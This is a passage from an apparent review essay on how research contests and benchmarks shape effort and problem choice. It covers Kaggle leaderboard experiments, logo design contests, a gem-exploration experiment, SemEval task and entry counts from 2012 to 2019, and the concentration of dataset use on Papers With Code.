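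To study larger contests, Lemus and Marshall fitted a model to 57 Kaggle competitions with an average of 894 teams. They simulated the same competitions without a leaderboard, assuming that players still knew their own scores. In the model, the leaderboard raised the number of submissions by 21% and the best score by 1.7%. The extra submissions came from strong players. In about a fifth of the competitions, however, the best score was lower with a leaderboard, since players who can see that they are far behind may give up.

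These results bear on whether scored work attracts people, which is part of the claim that entrants cluster. A ranking gets more effort from people who have already joined, but in the student trial it did not noticeably increase the number who joined. The trial also did not record what the students would otherwise have done with their time. If they gave up a more open-ended project, the result would fit Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of tasks that compete for effort, but if they only gave up leisure, such as watching television, the contest did not crowd out other work.

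Lemus and Marshall use the number of submissions as a proxy for diversity, but this can overstate it. In Boudreau and Lakhani's hidden-code group, 319 submissions contained only 27 approaches. Marot and colleagues describe an entrant whose program resubmitted a solution five times a day with slightly altered settings, a practice that adds hundreds of submissions to a contest but no new ideas. The solution reached the top of the public leaderboard through a lucky score, then fell to seventh place on the data the organisers had held back.

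*Contingent Prizes in Dynamic Contests* (Lemus and Marshall, 2023) reports a newer trial that kept the leaderboard but varied the prizes. It randomly assigned small groups of students at two universities to one of three prize rules. Under the usual rule, the leader at the end won all the money. Under the second, the leader two days before the end received 30% and the final leader received the rest. Under the third, the 30% went to the first player to pass a set score. The third rule produced better final results than the usual rule, and a model of the Kaggle contests suggested that well-timed prizes could match the usual results with about half the budget. Organisers can therefore influence when people work, but the trial again measured success by the best score. A prize for reaching a target quickly might well encourage people to tweak whatever already works, and the trial was not designed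 to detect that.

### Close rivals and original work

Ideas are easier to count in design. In *Creativity Under Fire*, Gross (2018) studied 122 online contests in which small businesses asked freelance designers for a logo. The average contest offered $250 to a single winner and attracted 33 designers and 96 designs. During the contest, the sponsor could rate designs from one to five stars. Designers could see their own ratings and how many rivals had received each rating, but not which rival designs had received them.

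Gross used image-comparison software to score how closely each design resembled the designer's earlier entries, from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for a copy. For instance, two logos by one designer that shared little beyond a circular frame scored 0.31, and two that differed mainly in their lettering scored 0.71.

Gross relied on sponsors logging on at unpredictable times, rather than randomising the ratings. Two designers might both have a five-star logo, but only one of them might know it when starting the next design. As a check, Gross looked at whether designers reused highly rated work before the rating came in, and found that they did not.

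After a first five-star rating, a designer's next entry was typically a near replica of the entry that earned it. The effect was about half as large if a rival also had five stars. Gross then estimated what a designer with a five-star logo would do late in a contest. The probability of submitting a variation on earlier work peaked at 46%, when no rival had five stars. The probability of submitting an original design peaked at 52%, when exactly one rival did. With three or more five-star rivals, the chance that the designer would stop competing approached 70%.

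The explanation depends on original work being risky but better on average. Gross tested this by paying professional designers to re-rate the 316 five-star logos on a ten-point scale. They rated the original designs higher than the variations and disagreed more about the originals.

This complicates the claim that competition makes people use the same methods. In Gross's contests, designers repeated themselves when they had a good entry and no serious rival, while crowding reduced originality by driving people out. Popular Kaggle contests have hundreds of teams, so they might seem well past the ideal number of rivals, although a team there can still aim for a medal, a job or a published description of its system.

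Contests with finely graded scores probably also encourage more tweaking. A logo's rating cannot rise above five stars, so a designer tied with a rival at that level gains little from another small change. On a benchmark, a little tuning can move a system from 90.1% past a rival at 90.2%. Gross's result may therefore depend on the coarse ratings, as well as on a sponsor who chose the winner by taste. The platform also banned copying, whereas researchers on a benchmark are expected to build on one another's work.

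### A known option among unknown ones

In the studies described so far, everyone worked on one problem. Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024), in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, let people choose among several options and asked whether information about one of them could leave the whole group worse off. The title refers to the joke about a man who looks for his keys under the streetlight because that is where he can see.

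They ran the experiment online in December 2024 with 180 participants, mostly students in Vienna. In each round, a group of five faced five mountains, each hiding one kind of gem. Each mountain had a 60% chance of holding topazes, 20% rubies and 20% diamonds. In one version a topaz was worth 1, a ruby 6 and a diamond 11. The players took turns picking a mountain and could see earlier picks. Once all five had chosen, everyone saw the gems in the chosen mountains, then played a second period with the gems in the same places. Several players could choose the same mountain, and each would receive its full value. In some rounds the players began with no information. In others they knew from the start that a particular mountain held topazes, or rubies, or diamonds.

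Knowing where the diamonds are is useful and knowing where the topazes are makes little difference, but knowing where the rubies are can discourage exploration. An unexplored mountain is worth 4 on average (0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.2 × 11), so a player who explores instead of taking the known ruby expects to lose 2 in the first period. There is a 20% chance of finding diamonds, which would be worth an extra 5 in the second period, or 1 on average, so the player does better on average by taking the ruby. But a diamond would also be worth an extra 5 to each of the other four players, so one player's exploration lowers that player's expected earnings by 1 and raises the others' by 4 in total.

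If all five players reason this way, they take the ruby twice and earn 12 each. With no information, they have nothing to lose by spreading out over all five mountains. They earn 4 on average in the first period and about 9 in the second, when everyone moves to the best gem found, for a total of about 13. The information is accurate, and players who cooperated could use it to earn more than 13. It lowers their earnings only because each player leaves the exploring to others.

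If topazes are worth 1 and rubies 6, the formulas in the paper imply that the effect occurs only when diamonds are worth between about 9.9 and 13.5. A selfish player would look for diamonds anyway if they were worth more, and taking the ruby is also best for the group if they are worth less.

Real players behaved roughly as predicted. When groups knew where the rubies were, they earned about 5% less than with no information. The share of unknown mountains they explored was 39 percentage points lower, and they were 56% less likely to find diamonds when there were any. Purely selfish players would never have found the diamonds, so some people explored at their own expense or misjudged the odds.

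The effect weakened when players had to compete for the gems. When only the first three to choose a mountain were paid, knowing about the rubies no longer reduced earnings, although it still cut exploration by about 20 percentage points. When only the first was paid, the information made no detectable difference.

A benchmark with published baselines is somewhat like the mountain of rubies, since a newcomer knows roughly what working on it will bring. The experiment is therefore relevant to the claims that entrants cluster on a few tasks and papers on a few datasets. It suggests that clustering depends heavily on how the rewards are shared. If only the holder of the best score got any credit, a crowded benchmark would soon lose its appeal. But a shared task that invites every team to publish a paper is closer to the version where everyone is paid in full, which produced the strongest streetlight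 effect. Research in general may also be closer to that version. Hoelzemann and colleagues cite an estimate that follow-up projects receive about 79% as many citations as the projects that reached a finding first.

### The choice of problem

None of these studies randomised which problems a research field takes up. Boudreau and Lakhani's programmers had already signed up for an algorithm contest, Lemus and Marshall's students all had the same function to complete, and Gross's designers were all answering a brief for a logo. The gem hunters did choose among options, but at the end of each period they learned the exact value of every mountain that anyone had picked. Critics worry about how researchers choose between tasks that a computer can score and tasks whose quality takes judgement to assess, and no participant faced that choice. The longest experiment lasted two weeks, whereas researchers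 decide what to work on over years, with supervisors, grants and reputations to consider.

Two more recent laboratory experiments on feedback can measure how much effort people put in, but, like the earlier work, they don't give participants different kinds of work to choose from. In *Evidence gathering under competitive and noncompetitive rewards* (2024), 400 students at Florida State University turned over cards to gather evidence before making forecasts. The experimenters varied whether pay was competitive and whether students learned their peers' scores, how many cards their peers had turned over, both or neither. Separating the two kinds of feedback is useful because a leaderboard with published code reveals both results and methods. In *Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (2025), participants made bids in two stages and received feedback in between.

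The second half of Hoelzemann and colleagues' paper, which uses records of medical research from 1980 to 2019, comes closest to evidence about a whole field. Scientists looking for the genetic cause of a disease can choose from more than 19,000 genes, and an early, moderately promising gene could act like the rubies. Research on Tangier disease, a rare condition that causes very low levels of "good" cholesterol, followed this pattern. A 1982 study found a moderate link to one gene, which attracted attention for years. Scientists did not identify the true cause, a different gene, until 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, an inherited bowel condition, found only weak leads. Scientists searched more widely and found the cause sooner, in 1991, although the two diseases had received a similar number of publications.

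The same pattern held across thousands of diseases. Scientists were 16 percentage points less likely to make a later breakthrough on diseases where the best gene found before 2000 was middling than on diseases where all the early genes looked weak. A middling discovery delayed the breakthrough by 2.8 years on average, and the number of new genes that scientists tested fell sharply after it. A drop in the amount of exploration is closer to crowding out than a drop in its share would be.

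Diseases with middling early leads might simply have been harder to solve. To account for this, Hoelzemann and colleagues used the fact that a human gene is cheaper to study if mice have it too. Scientists tended to test those genes first, and whether they were middling leads for a particular disease was largely a matter of luck. The delay remained when they used only this source of variation. One weakness is that the study measures breakthroughs with a score that depends partly on how many sources support the link between a gene and a disease. A neglected gene will have few sources, so neglect may lower its score even if the gene matters.

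The genetics research involved no contest or leaderboard. Published evidence was enough to draw scientists toward a known option and away from unknown ones. The scientists were choosing among genes, all of which they could test in similar ways. The data do not cover scientists who might have studied something other than genes.

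## Counting tasks and entrants: the SemEval study

SemEval is an annual series of contests on the meaning of text. Its organisers offer about a dozen tasks a year, and teams enter whichever they like, a choice that the experiments left out. The tasks have ranged from judging the mood of a tweet to turning a sentence into a graph of its meaning. Entry is free and open to anyone, according to SemEval's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The contest records show which tasks the organisers offered and which ones teams chose.

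Wysocki, Florea and Freitas (2020), in *What is SemEval evaluating?*, catalogued 96 tasks from 2012 to 2019. They concluded that SemEval was becoming "heavily biased towards solving classification/regression problems", meaning tasks whose answer is a label or a number. They also thought participants were concentrating on easier tasks, which was partly wasting the community's potential to address long-term challenges. Their counts are good evidence of this concentration but much weaker evidence that it wasted potential.

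### What they counted

Wysocki and colleagues read the papers and websites describing each task and recorded its type, inputs, outputs, metrics and languages by hand. They took citation counts from Google Scholar and checked the lists of citing works for errors. They sorted the tasks into six groups. Sentiment analysis covers opinions and emotions. Semantic analysis includes measuring how similar two sentences are and parsing a sentence into a representation of its meaning. Information extraction covers finding facts, times and arguments in documents. The remaining groups are machine translation, question answering, and "other", which includes tasks such as simplifying vocabulary.

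They counted only teams that submitted results, since many more sign up. A team that entered three tasks in one year counted three times, so their figures are numbers of entries. The published version (Wysocki, Florea and colleagues, 2021) has the same title and abstract as the 2020 preprint and adds a fourth author, Dónal Landers. The same four people also wrote a companion study of how entrants built their systems, *Architectures of Meaning* (Wysocki, Florea and colleagues, 2021). It gives a total of 1,893 entries, against 1,883 in the preprint, which is too small a difference to matter.

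Entries rose from 62 in 2012 to 646 in 2019. They grew by about 30% a year until 2018, then more than doubled in 2019. The table combines figures from the preprint and the companion study. The entries for sentiment and semantic analysis are estimates calculated from percentages in those papers. The citation counts include only citations that the task description papers had received by 2019 from outside SemEval's own proceedings.

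| Group | Tasks | Entries | Entries per task | Citations per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 21 | about 1,070 | 51 | 136 |
| Semantic analysis | 34 | about 450 | 13 | 71 |
| Information extraction | 19 | 235 | 12 | 52 |
| Translation, question answering and other | 22 | about 140 | 6 | 32 |

Sentiment analysis accounted for 22% of the tasks but about 57% of the entries, so entrants clearly clustered there. Other researchers were interested in it too. Sentiment tasks received 41% of the outside citations, close to their share of entries up to 2018, which was about 42%. (The 2019 tasks had had little time to attract citations.) At least before 2019, then, sentiment analysis was not popular just because people were looking for an easy contest.

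### Where the new entries came from

The preprint's totals are enough to test whether sentiment analysis grew at the expense of everything else. Wysocki and colleagues report 646 entries in 2019, 129% more than in 2018, and 1,148 entries from 2017 to 2019. That gives 282 entries for 2018 and 220 for 2017. They also report each year's entries outside sentiment analysis, and subtracting these from the totals gives the sentiment entries.

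| Year | Sentiment analysis | All other tasks | Total | Share of sentiment analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 88 | 132 | 220 | 40% |
| 2018 | 167 | 115 | 282 | 59% |
| 2019 | 542 | 104 | 646 | 84% |

In two years, sentiment analysis gained 454 entries and the other tasks lost 28. Even if all 28 had moved to sentiment tasks, they would make up only 6% of the gain. The other tasks' share of entries fell from 60% to 16%, but would have fallen to 20% even if they had kept all 132 entries. About nine-tenths of the fall in share therefore comes from the growth of sentiment analysis.

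The loss of 28 may also reflect an unusually high count in the starting year. If sentiment analysis accounted for 40% of entries from 2013 to 2017, as Wysocki and colleagues report, the other tasks averaged about 107 entries a year, compared with about 110 in 2018 and 2019. The organisers also cancelled one task in 2019 and ran four sentiment tasks instead of three, which probably left entrants with fewer alternatives.

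These net figures could hide a good deal of movement. If 50 experienced teams had left semantic analysis for sentiment analysis and 40 beginners had replaced them, the totals would show a loss of only ten. The other tasks might also have grown along with the field if sentiment tasks had not absorbed the newcomers. The totals do, however, rule out a surge made up mainly of teams abandoning other SemEval tasks.

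### Entries and output types

Wysocki and colleagues also compared tasks by output type. They distinguished 25 types of input and output and grouped them into five clusters:

- text and its parts, such as paragraphs, sentences and words, along with numbers
- scores, class labels and probability distributions
- entities, attributes, topics and trees
- questions, answers and queries
- more elaborate structures, such as programs, timelines, knowledge bases and graphs of meaning

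From 2012 to 2017, tasks with outputs in the last two clusters attracted an average of 8.3 teams, while the rest attracted 13.9. In 2018 and 2019, the averages were 7 for the last two clusters and 43.5 for the rest. At first sight, entrants increasingly avoided tasks with complex outputs.

Much of the gap comes from sentiment analysis, whose outputs are nearly all labels and scores. The averages fit the yearly totals if about 11 of the 73 earlier tasks and 2 of the 23 later ones had complex outputs. Without the 14 earlier sentiment tasks, the average for simple outputs in that period falls from 13.9 to about 10.6, not far above the 8.3 for complex ones. Without the seven later sentiment tasks, the later average for simple outputs falls from 43.5 to about 15. The remaining gap in the later period, 15 against 7, is wider, but the 7 is apparently an average of only two tasks. One was probably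 a contest in answering mathematical questions, which only three teams entered.

By the same arithmetic, tasks outside sentiment analysis attracted an average of about 10 entries in 2012–2017 and about 14 in 2018–2019, so they did not become less popular individually.

The clusters are also a poor guide to how easy a task is to score. The first cluster, which counts as simple, includes free text, the hardest output to score automatically. Programs count as complex, although a computer can run them and check the results. Computers could score almost everything in SemEval. Across all the subtasks, organisers used F1 105 times, recall 51 times, precision 49 times and accuracy 26 times. They used human judgement twice, in a 2016 task on extracting taxonomies and a 2017 task that included generating sentences from graphs of meaning.

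SemEval can therefore show how researchers choose among problems that a computer can score, but not whether they avoid problems that need human judgement, because entrants almost never had the chance to choose one. Only one team entered a 2017 task on turning English commands into program code. One entered a 2018 task on converting expressions of time into a standard form, and four entered another on working out which person a phrase in a conversation refers to. A fixed rule can check the answers to all three of these unpopular tasks, which probably put people off because they took more work to enter.

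Wysocki and colleagues similarly suggest that ready-made machine learning libraries suit standard classification tasks better than other tasks. This may explain part of the surge, but sentiment analysis was popular before such libraries could have made much difference. *Sentiment Analysis in SemEval* (2025), a review of these contests, records 44 teams in the 2013 task and 46 in 2014, and the best sentiment systems did not switch mainly to deep learning until 2017. Sentiment analysis is also attractive because tweets are short and anybody can read them.

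### What the organisers offered

The mix of tasks changed less than the mix of entries. Sentiment analysis had four tasks in 2016, three in both 2017 and 2018, and four in 2019, but its share of entries more than doubled between 2017 and 2019. Some kinds of variety did decline. The organisers ran about five semantic analysis tasks a year until 2017 and two a year after that. They included languages other than English 10 times in 2016 and 14 times in 2017, but only 5 times in 2018 and 3 times in 2019.

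Wysocki and colleagues also describe a significant decrease in the variety of outputs and metrics. They counted 29 metrics, of which the top five accounted for 84% of all uses. Two-thirds of the rarest metrics appeared between 2015 and 2017, when organisers were also experimenting most with inputs and outputs. But the decline they describe covers only the two years after this period, and they report no statistical test of it. It might be the start of a longer decline or just a pause.

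Tasks with the same output type can pose different problems. Sentiment tasks began in 2013 with at most three classes and had seven by 2019. In between, organisers asked systems to identify opinions about particular features of a product, measure the intensity of eleven emotions, and detect irony. Detecting irony is harder than labelling a sentence as positive or negative, though it is just as easy to score.

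SemEval held only four translation tasks in eight years and none in the last two, but this is not a loss to the field. Wysocki and colleagues point out that translation has its own conference, WMT, which attracts more participants in that area. In a survey of 138 shared-task participants, reported in *Towards transparency in NLP shared tasks* (2021), 46% had entered contests connected with WMT, 38% SemEval, and 23% another conference, CoNLL. Because translation is a leading example of a task with open-ended output, a study of SemEval alone will make language research look more focused on labels than it is.

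Organisers may favour the kinds of task that attract many entrants. Wysocki and colleagues noted that six sentiment tasks were planned for 2020, up from four. The SemEval *Call for Task Proposals* for 2026 shows how this could happen. Reviewers judge proposals on novelty and prefer new tasks to repeats, all else being equal, but they also ask whether a task is likely to attract enough participants. A proposer who looked up past entries would see that a task on labelling emotions was a safer choice than one on parsing times. Nobody has measured how often reviewers reject a task for lack of likely entrants, so the strength of this pressure is unknown.

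### Methods

The companion study suggests that entrants had not settled on one kind of system by 2019, even if they were concentrating on one kind of task. Wysocki and colleagues searched the system descriptions for 151 standard components, such as types of classifier or ways of preparing text, and looked at which ones appeared together. The 100 strongest pairings involved 28 different components in 2012, 67 in 2016 and 2017, 64 in 2018 and 56 in 2019.

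The figure for 2012 covers only semantic analysis tasks, which exaggerates the early growth. In a test, about a third of the components the search picked out were mistakes. The fall in 2019 might be an early sign of convergence, since neural networks dominated the entries that year and most of the papers were about sentiment analysis. But support vector machines, an older method, were among the ten most common components in both 2013 and 2019, and systems built on them beat neural networks in some tasks in 2018 and 2019.

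### The claim about long-term challenges

Wysocki and colleagues see two functions in SemEval. It pushes research forward, and it gives people at the start of their careers a way in. They believe the teaching function is eclipsing the research function, and that "unaddressed and complex NLP tasks" are being overlooked as a result. ("NLP" is natural language processing, the study of language by computer.)

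This would reduce the field's capacity for long-term work only if the hundreds of new entrants could otherwise have worked on the harder tasks. If many of them were students on a course, they probably could not have. Teachers do use such contests for coursework. *Project Proposal* (2025), a list of student projects from the Politecnico di Torino, describes tasks that appear to come from SemEval-2026. It recommends that students skip a subtask requiring a model that handles both images and text. A student who follows this advice adds an entry to the easier subtask without taking a serious competitor away from the harder one.

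The number of papers is also some evidence that many entrants were casual. The companion study counted 1,314 system papers for 1,893 entries, or about 69%, compared with about 91% in the sample of shared tasks from 2014 to 2016 described below. The comparison is rough, because the sample included other contests and the companion study's counts are not entirely consistent. Its figures for the smaller groups of tasks imply 143 entries but 235 papers, so it may have missed some entries or assigned some papers to the wrong group. If it missed entries in the smaller groups, those tasks were somewhat more popular than the table above suggests.

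SemEval entries are also not a good measure of long-term research, because someone who spends five years on how to represent meaning may never enter a contest. An absence of entries in a difficult area would be worrying if papers on that area were also becoming rarer elsewhere. Wysocki and colleagues collected 2,265 papers from a leading language conference for the companion study, but they used them to build their list of components, not to compare topics. Without such a comparison, they cannot rule out that the rise of sentiment analysis reflects a change in the whole field that would have happened without contests.

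The counts do not rule out weaker versions of the claim. Hundreds of extra entries must take up some of organisers' and reviewers' limited time. Beginners may also stay with the subject of their first contest, in which case a surge of sentiment entries in 2019 would affect research topics some years later. Most teams publish a paper with their names on it, so researchers could check this by comparing the later publications of people who entered a sentiment task in 2019 with those of people who entered another task that year.

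The period is also short, and most of the change took place in one year, when sentiment entries more than tripled. Up to 2018, growth was steady, and sentiment analysis took a little over two-fifths of the entries. A count that stopped a year earlier would probably have led to a milder conclusion.

### New tasks at other venues

Nissim, Abzianidze and colleagues (2017), in *Sharing Is Caring*, take a more favourable view of shared tasks as a whole. They observe that new ones regularly appear on topics with little research or few resources, especially at workshops and smaller conferences. If so, a study of one large series would miss much of the variety. The survey of 138 participants also suggests wide variety, since respondents named 58 shared tasks that were not on its list, and many tasks were named only once.

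Nissim and colleagues give no count of these new topics, so their observation is an informed impression. They did review about 100 shared tasks held between 2014 and 2016 at SemEval, CoNLL, WMT and two European series, EVALITA and CLEF, but they chose the sample arbitrarily and used it to study who takes part, not what topics the tasks cover. The sample contained about 910 entries, or roughly nine per task.

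Niche tasks seem to exist but stay small. Nissim and colleagues report that organisers entered their own contest in 5.8% of tasks, and that those tasks averaged only 3.5 participating teams. They infer that organisers tend to do this in small, specialised tasks. This is compatible with the SemEval counts, in which the unusual tasks drew only a few teams each.

Small tasks may still be worth holding. Even a task with four teams produces a dataset, a scoring script and a description of what was tried. Nissim and colleagues also consider shared tasks a good place to publish negative results, because organisers accept papers from nearly all the teams, including those that did badly. A team whose unusual approach fails can still publish a paper about it, which is harder at a conference where reviewers expect a new best score.

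They worry more about secrecy, and about teams that tune systems to the quirks of a dataset, than about which problems get chosen. They propose that the main competition require teams to share all the code and data they use, and that organisers ask explicitly what did not work. Sharing would make unfamiliar tasks easier to enter the second time they run, but it would do the same for popular tasks, so it might not change the balance between them.

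### SemEval since 2020

No comparable count of tasks and entries seems to exist for 2020 to 2026. The nearest recent work, Xiao's *Beyond Free-Form Generation* (2026), is about system design. It covers 76 systems from 26 contests held by SemEval, WMT and the Text REtrieval Conference between 2023 and 2025. Of the 39 systems that used a large language model and documented their outputs, 29 combined freely generated text with a component that scored, ranked or selected answers. This makes output type a less reliable guide to how hard a task is to enter, since the same model can now pick a label or write a paragraph.

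Xiao also studied 42 language-related contests launched on Kaggle since 2021. Twenty were ordinary language tasks, only one of which required generating text. Fifteen others were less conventional, such as controlling software agents or constructing programs. Only one team entered SemEval's program-writing task in 2017, so researchers may still return to a task that draws few entrants. Xiao included only contests with publicly described solutions and didn't track changes over time, so these figures provide little evidence about a trend.

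Recent SemEval tasks show how organisers fit unusual topics into answers that are easy to score. A 2021 task tested whether systems could tell different meanings of a word apart, within and across languages. SemEval (2021) describes it as binary classification, which removed the need for a fixed dictionary of meanings. A 2026 task concerns the similarity of stories, on which readers may reasonably disagree. Annotators read a story and two alternatives and decide which alternative is more like the first story, and in one track the systems do the same.

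This kind of simplification can distort a problem. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (2026) re-examines a 2020 SemEval task on how the meanings of words change over time. The task treated change mainly as a word gaining or losing separate senses, or using some more than before. The paper accepts that this was practical for annotation and scoring, but argues that it was too narrow to capture gradual change. Later researchers inherited this definition because the task had become the most influential shared benchmark on the subject. A count of topics would record the task as adding to SemEval's variety, but would not show what its format left out.

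Other recent tasks are more open-ended. One of the projects on the Turin list asks systems to write jokes in English, Spanish or Chinese. Each joke must include two specified words that rarely occur together, or relate to a given news headline, so that systems cannot copy one from the web. People then judge which jokes they prefer. SemEval also rewards organisers for originality. Its 2021 award for best task went to an information extraction task, on criteria that included creativity and careful design but not turnout (*Best Task, Best Paper!!*).

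Recent entry figures are hard to compare with those from before 2020 because contest websites display the number of people who registered, which can be far higher than the number of teams that submit. In 2026, more than 1,000 people signed up for a task on detecting political polarisation in online posts, but only 67 teams made final submissions. A task on everyday knowledge of different cultures had about 140 registrations and 62 final teams. Sentiment analysis was still popular, with one task that year receiving 112 final submissions, but the cultural task attracted over four times as many teams as the average task outside sentiment analysis in 2018–2019. It also covered more than 30 combinations of language and culture, whereas in 2019 the organisers had included languages other than English only three times.

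For 2022, the *MultiCoNER* page on CodaLab, a contest-hosting website, lists 442 registrations for detecting condescending language, 258 for judging whether two news articles cover the same story, and 183 for answering questions about recipes and cooking videos. This order is what one would expect from the SemEval study, but a task with video also requires more data and computing. These examples can't show whether variety has risen or fallen since 2019.

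### What Wysocki and colleagues recommend

One of Wysocki and colleagues' three recommendations to SemEval's organisers is to give priority to tasks with a clear case for their novelty and the challenge they pose. The 2026 call already favours new tasks, but its question about likely participants could still count against such tasks. Reviewers could set that question aside when filling a few places each year.

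They also want SemEval to separate tasks meant for competition or teaching from research tasks. This would fit their evidence, since a large turnout is a success for a task that introduces students to the field, while a research task might need only a handful of capable teams. The proposal resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to give easily measured work and hard-to-measure work to different people. However, a label such as "research task" could put off newcomers who might have coped, and reduce entries further.

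Finally, they ask organisers to record task and submission details in a structured form. They had to extract this information by hand from papers that vary in structure and detail. If SemEval published each task's output type, metrics and number of submitting teams every year, anyone could extend the count past 2019. If each participant also had a consistent identifier, researchers could see how many beginners come back and whether they move on to harder tasks.

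## Counting dataset use: concentration on a few benchmarks

SemEval's records cover only people who entered a contest. Most researchers never enter one, but nearly all who build a new method test it on a dataset and name that dataset in their paper. Several groups have counted how often each dataset is used across tens of thousands of papers. They found that a small minority of datasets gets most of the use, and that the imbalance grew between 2015 and 2020. These findings don't establish whether researchers were studying fewer problems as a result.

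### Papers With Code

Most counts of dataset use rely on Papers With Code, a website that opened in 2018 and linked machine learning papers to their code, datasets and scores. Anyone could add a task or a result, and the site's software searched preprints for other papers that used the same dataset. Koch, Denton and colleagues downloaded the collection in June 2021 for *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021). It contained 4,384 datasets and 60,647 papers that the site associated with them.

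The software linked a paper to a dataset if the dataset's name appeared in it several times, so a paper that only discussed a dataset could be counted as using it. Koch and colleagues kept a link only if the paper and the dataset shared a task label. Some of the most popular datasets, including ImageNet and MNIST, had no task labels because nobody had labelled the papers that introduced them, so two of the researchers labelled the 90 most widely used of these datasets by hand. They left out the other 550, which accounted for about 10% of all uses, and any dataset that only its creators had used. Because the Gini coefficient is unreliable for tiny groups, they then kept only broad tasks with more than 34 papers. That left 133 task communities, such as sentiment analysis and face recognition, with 26,691 papers and 49,008 uses of 2,063 datasets.

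Koch and colleagues looked up all 46,774 papers that ten leading conferences published from 2015 to 2020 and found 59% of them on the site. The papers it covered had received 89% of the citations, so the missing ones were mostly little cited.

The site's coverage of scores was patchier. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) examined a random 365 of the papers that cited 20 datasets. Fourteen had set a new best score, which implies about 291 such papers in all. The site listed 95, so Ott and colleagues concluded that it captured about a third of best results. Fourteen is a small number to extrapolate from, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to a half. The records were also inconsistent. *A curated, ontology-based, large-scale knowledge graph of artificial intelligence tasks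 and benchmarks* (Blagec, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) reports that cleaning them up for analysis turned up more than 800 names for metrics, with over 60 variants of a single metric in some cases.

Papers with Code closed in July 2025, according to Coursera. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, preserves the site's score tables and links between papers and code in its *paperswithcode Archive*, but *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) describes the loss as not fully recoverable. Niels Rogge of Hugging Face has since begun to rebuild the site. In *Reviving Papers with Code*, which he posted as nielz_r, he explained that AI agents read the papers and build the leaderboards while he checks the results. Researchers counting dataset use after 2025 now mostly depend on software like this.

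### Concentration within a task

Koch and colleagues measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which they calculated separately for each task. If papers on a task use $n$ datasets, and $x_i$ is the number of uses of dataset $i$, the coefficient is

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average number of uses. Suppose papers on some task use four datasets 2, 2, 2 and 14 times. The popular dataset differs from each of the others by 12, and the formula counts each pair twice, so the differences add up to 2 × 3 × 12 = 72. The average is 5, so the denominator is 2 × 4² × 5 = 160, and $G$ is 0.45. With only four datasets, however, $G$ cannot exceed 0.75 even if one dataset gets all the use. To correct for this, Koch and colleagues multiplied by $n/(n-1)$, here 4/3, which gives 0.60.

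That was the median for their tasks in 2020. To estimate the trend, they fitted a statistical model that allowed for each task's size, age and usual level of concentration. The model predicted a rise of 0.113 from 2015 to 2020. In the example, a slightly smaller rise, from 0.50 to 0.60, would mean that the popular dataset went from 10 uses to 14 while the other three stayed at 2.

The trend held under a different measure of evenness. It also held when the analysis included all 269 broad tasks instead of the largest 133, except among the smallest tasks.

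A rising coefficient can describe quite different events, though, as two invented cases show.

| Uses of each dataset before | Uses of each dataset after | Gini before | Gini after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 14 | 2, 2, 2, 34 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 10, 10 | 10, 10, and eight new datasets with 1 each | 0 | 0.57 |

In the first case, newcomers all choose the popular dataset and nobody abandons the others. In the second, the number of datasets for the task grows from two to ten, and the coefficient rises because the new ones have few users. Something like the second case probably explains part of the rise. Koch and colleagues found that most task communities had created more datasets than they had borrowed from elsewhere, but used the ones they created less.

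Better record-keeping could have had a similar effect. The site held 39% of the leading conferences' papers from 2015 and 69% of those from 2020, and fuller records would include more of the rarely used datasets. The model adjusts for the number of papers in each task, which should remove some of this effect but perhaps not all.

### The partial exception of language processing

Concentration rose more slowly in language tasks than in other tasks. In the main model, the yearly growth factor for concentration was 1.10, with a multiplier of 0.92 for language tasks, which gives about 1.01, or almost no growth. In other versions of the model, concentration in language tasks rose or fell somewhat. The difference between language and other tasks was not statistically significant when Koch and colleagues included all 269 broad tasks, so the evidence for slower growth in language tasks is at most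 suggestive.

Language researchers also used data from other tasks less often. Such data made up about 27% of dataset use in the median language community, compared with 72% in computer vision. Koch and colleagues suggest that language communities, which were larger (a median of 76 dataset uses against 55), may have been cohesive enough to make their own data. They also suggest that text may be easier to collect and label than images.

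Shared tasks might be a third explanation for the variety, although Koch and colleagues did not test it. SemEval alone produces about a dozen new datasets a year, each for a particular problem. If contests supply much of the variety, they may counteract one kind of narrowing while contributing to others.

### Who makes the popular datasets

Of the 43,140 dataset uses that Koch and colleagues could trace, more than half involved datasets from twelve institutions. They assigned each dataset to the institution of its paper's last author, so a single very popular dataset can put an institution on the list. When they relaxed their rules and counted more of the site's automatic links, the number of institutions fell to nine, with Princeton first, presumably because ImageNet's 2009 paper came from there.

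Koch and colleagues worry that widely used datasets may let a few well-funded organisations influence which questions researchers study. Their main example is face recognition, where researchers relied on eight datasets. Companies, the US military or the Chinese government were the only funders of four of these, which accounted for about a third of all uses. Creators later withdrew two of the eight, one after a privacy controversy. However, Koch and colleagues did not test whether funders' interests had changed what researchers worked on.

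Koch and colleagues also give reasons to expect some concentration, and even to welcome it. A benchmark needs many users before a field can tell whether it measures anything useful, and results are easier to compare when everyone uses the same one. Large datasets are expensive, and some require material that few organisations have, such as medical records or logs from self-driving cars. When a rich laboratory pays for the data, poorer ones can take part. For these reasons, Koch and colleagues decline to call many of the trends good or bad. They worry about the degree of concentration, which they think can make progress look greater than it is.

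### Few datasets, many problems

Koch and colleagues calculated the coefficient within each task, so it could not show whether the number of tasks was falling. Researchers could concentrate on one dataset in every task while the number of tasks grew. They also reuse datasets across tasks. ImageNet began as a collection for recognising and locating objects, and researchers now use it to evaluate systems that generate images. Only 7.5% of the image-generation papers tested their systems on data made for that task. This reuse may lead to poor tests of the new problem, but it also shows that a few datasets can serve many problems.

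Papers on a single method can also be spread across many datasets. SMOTE generates artificial examples of a rare category in a dataset, such as fraudulent payments. According to *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), 73 papers on the method used 775 datasets, 552 of them only once. The count depends on what qualifies as a separate dataset. Grouping versions of the same data into families reduces the total to 491, and the most popular family appears in 42 papers, while its most popular version appears in 29.

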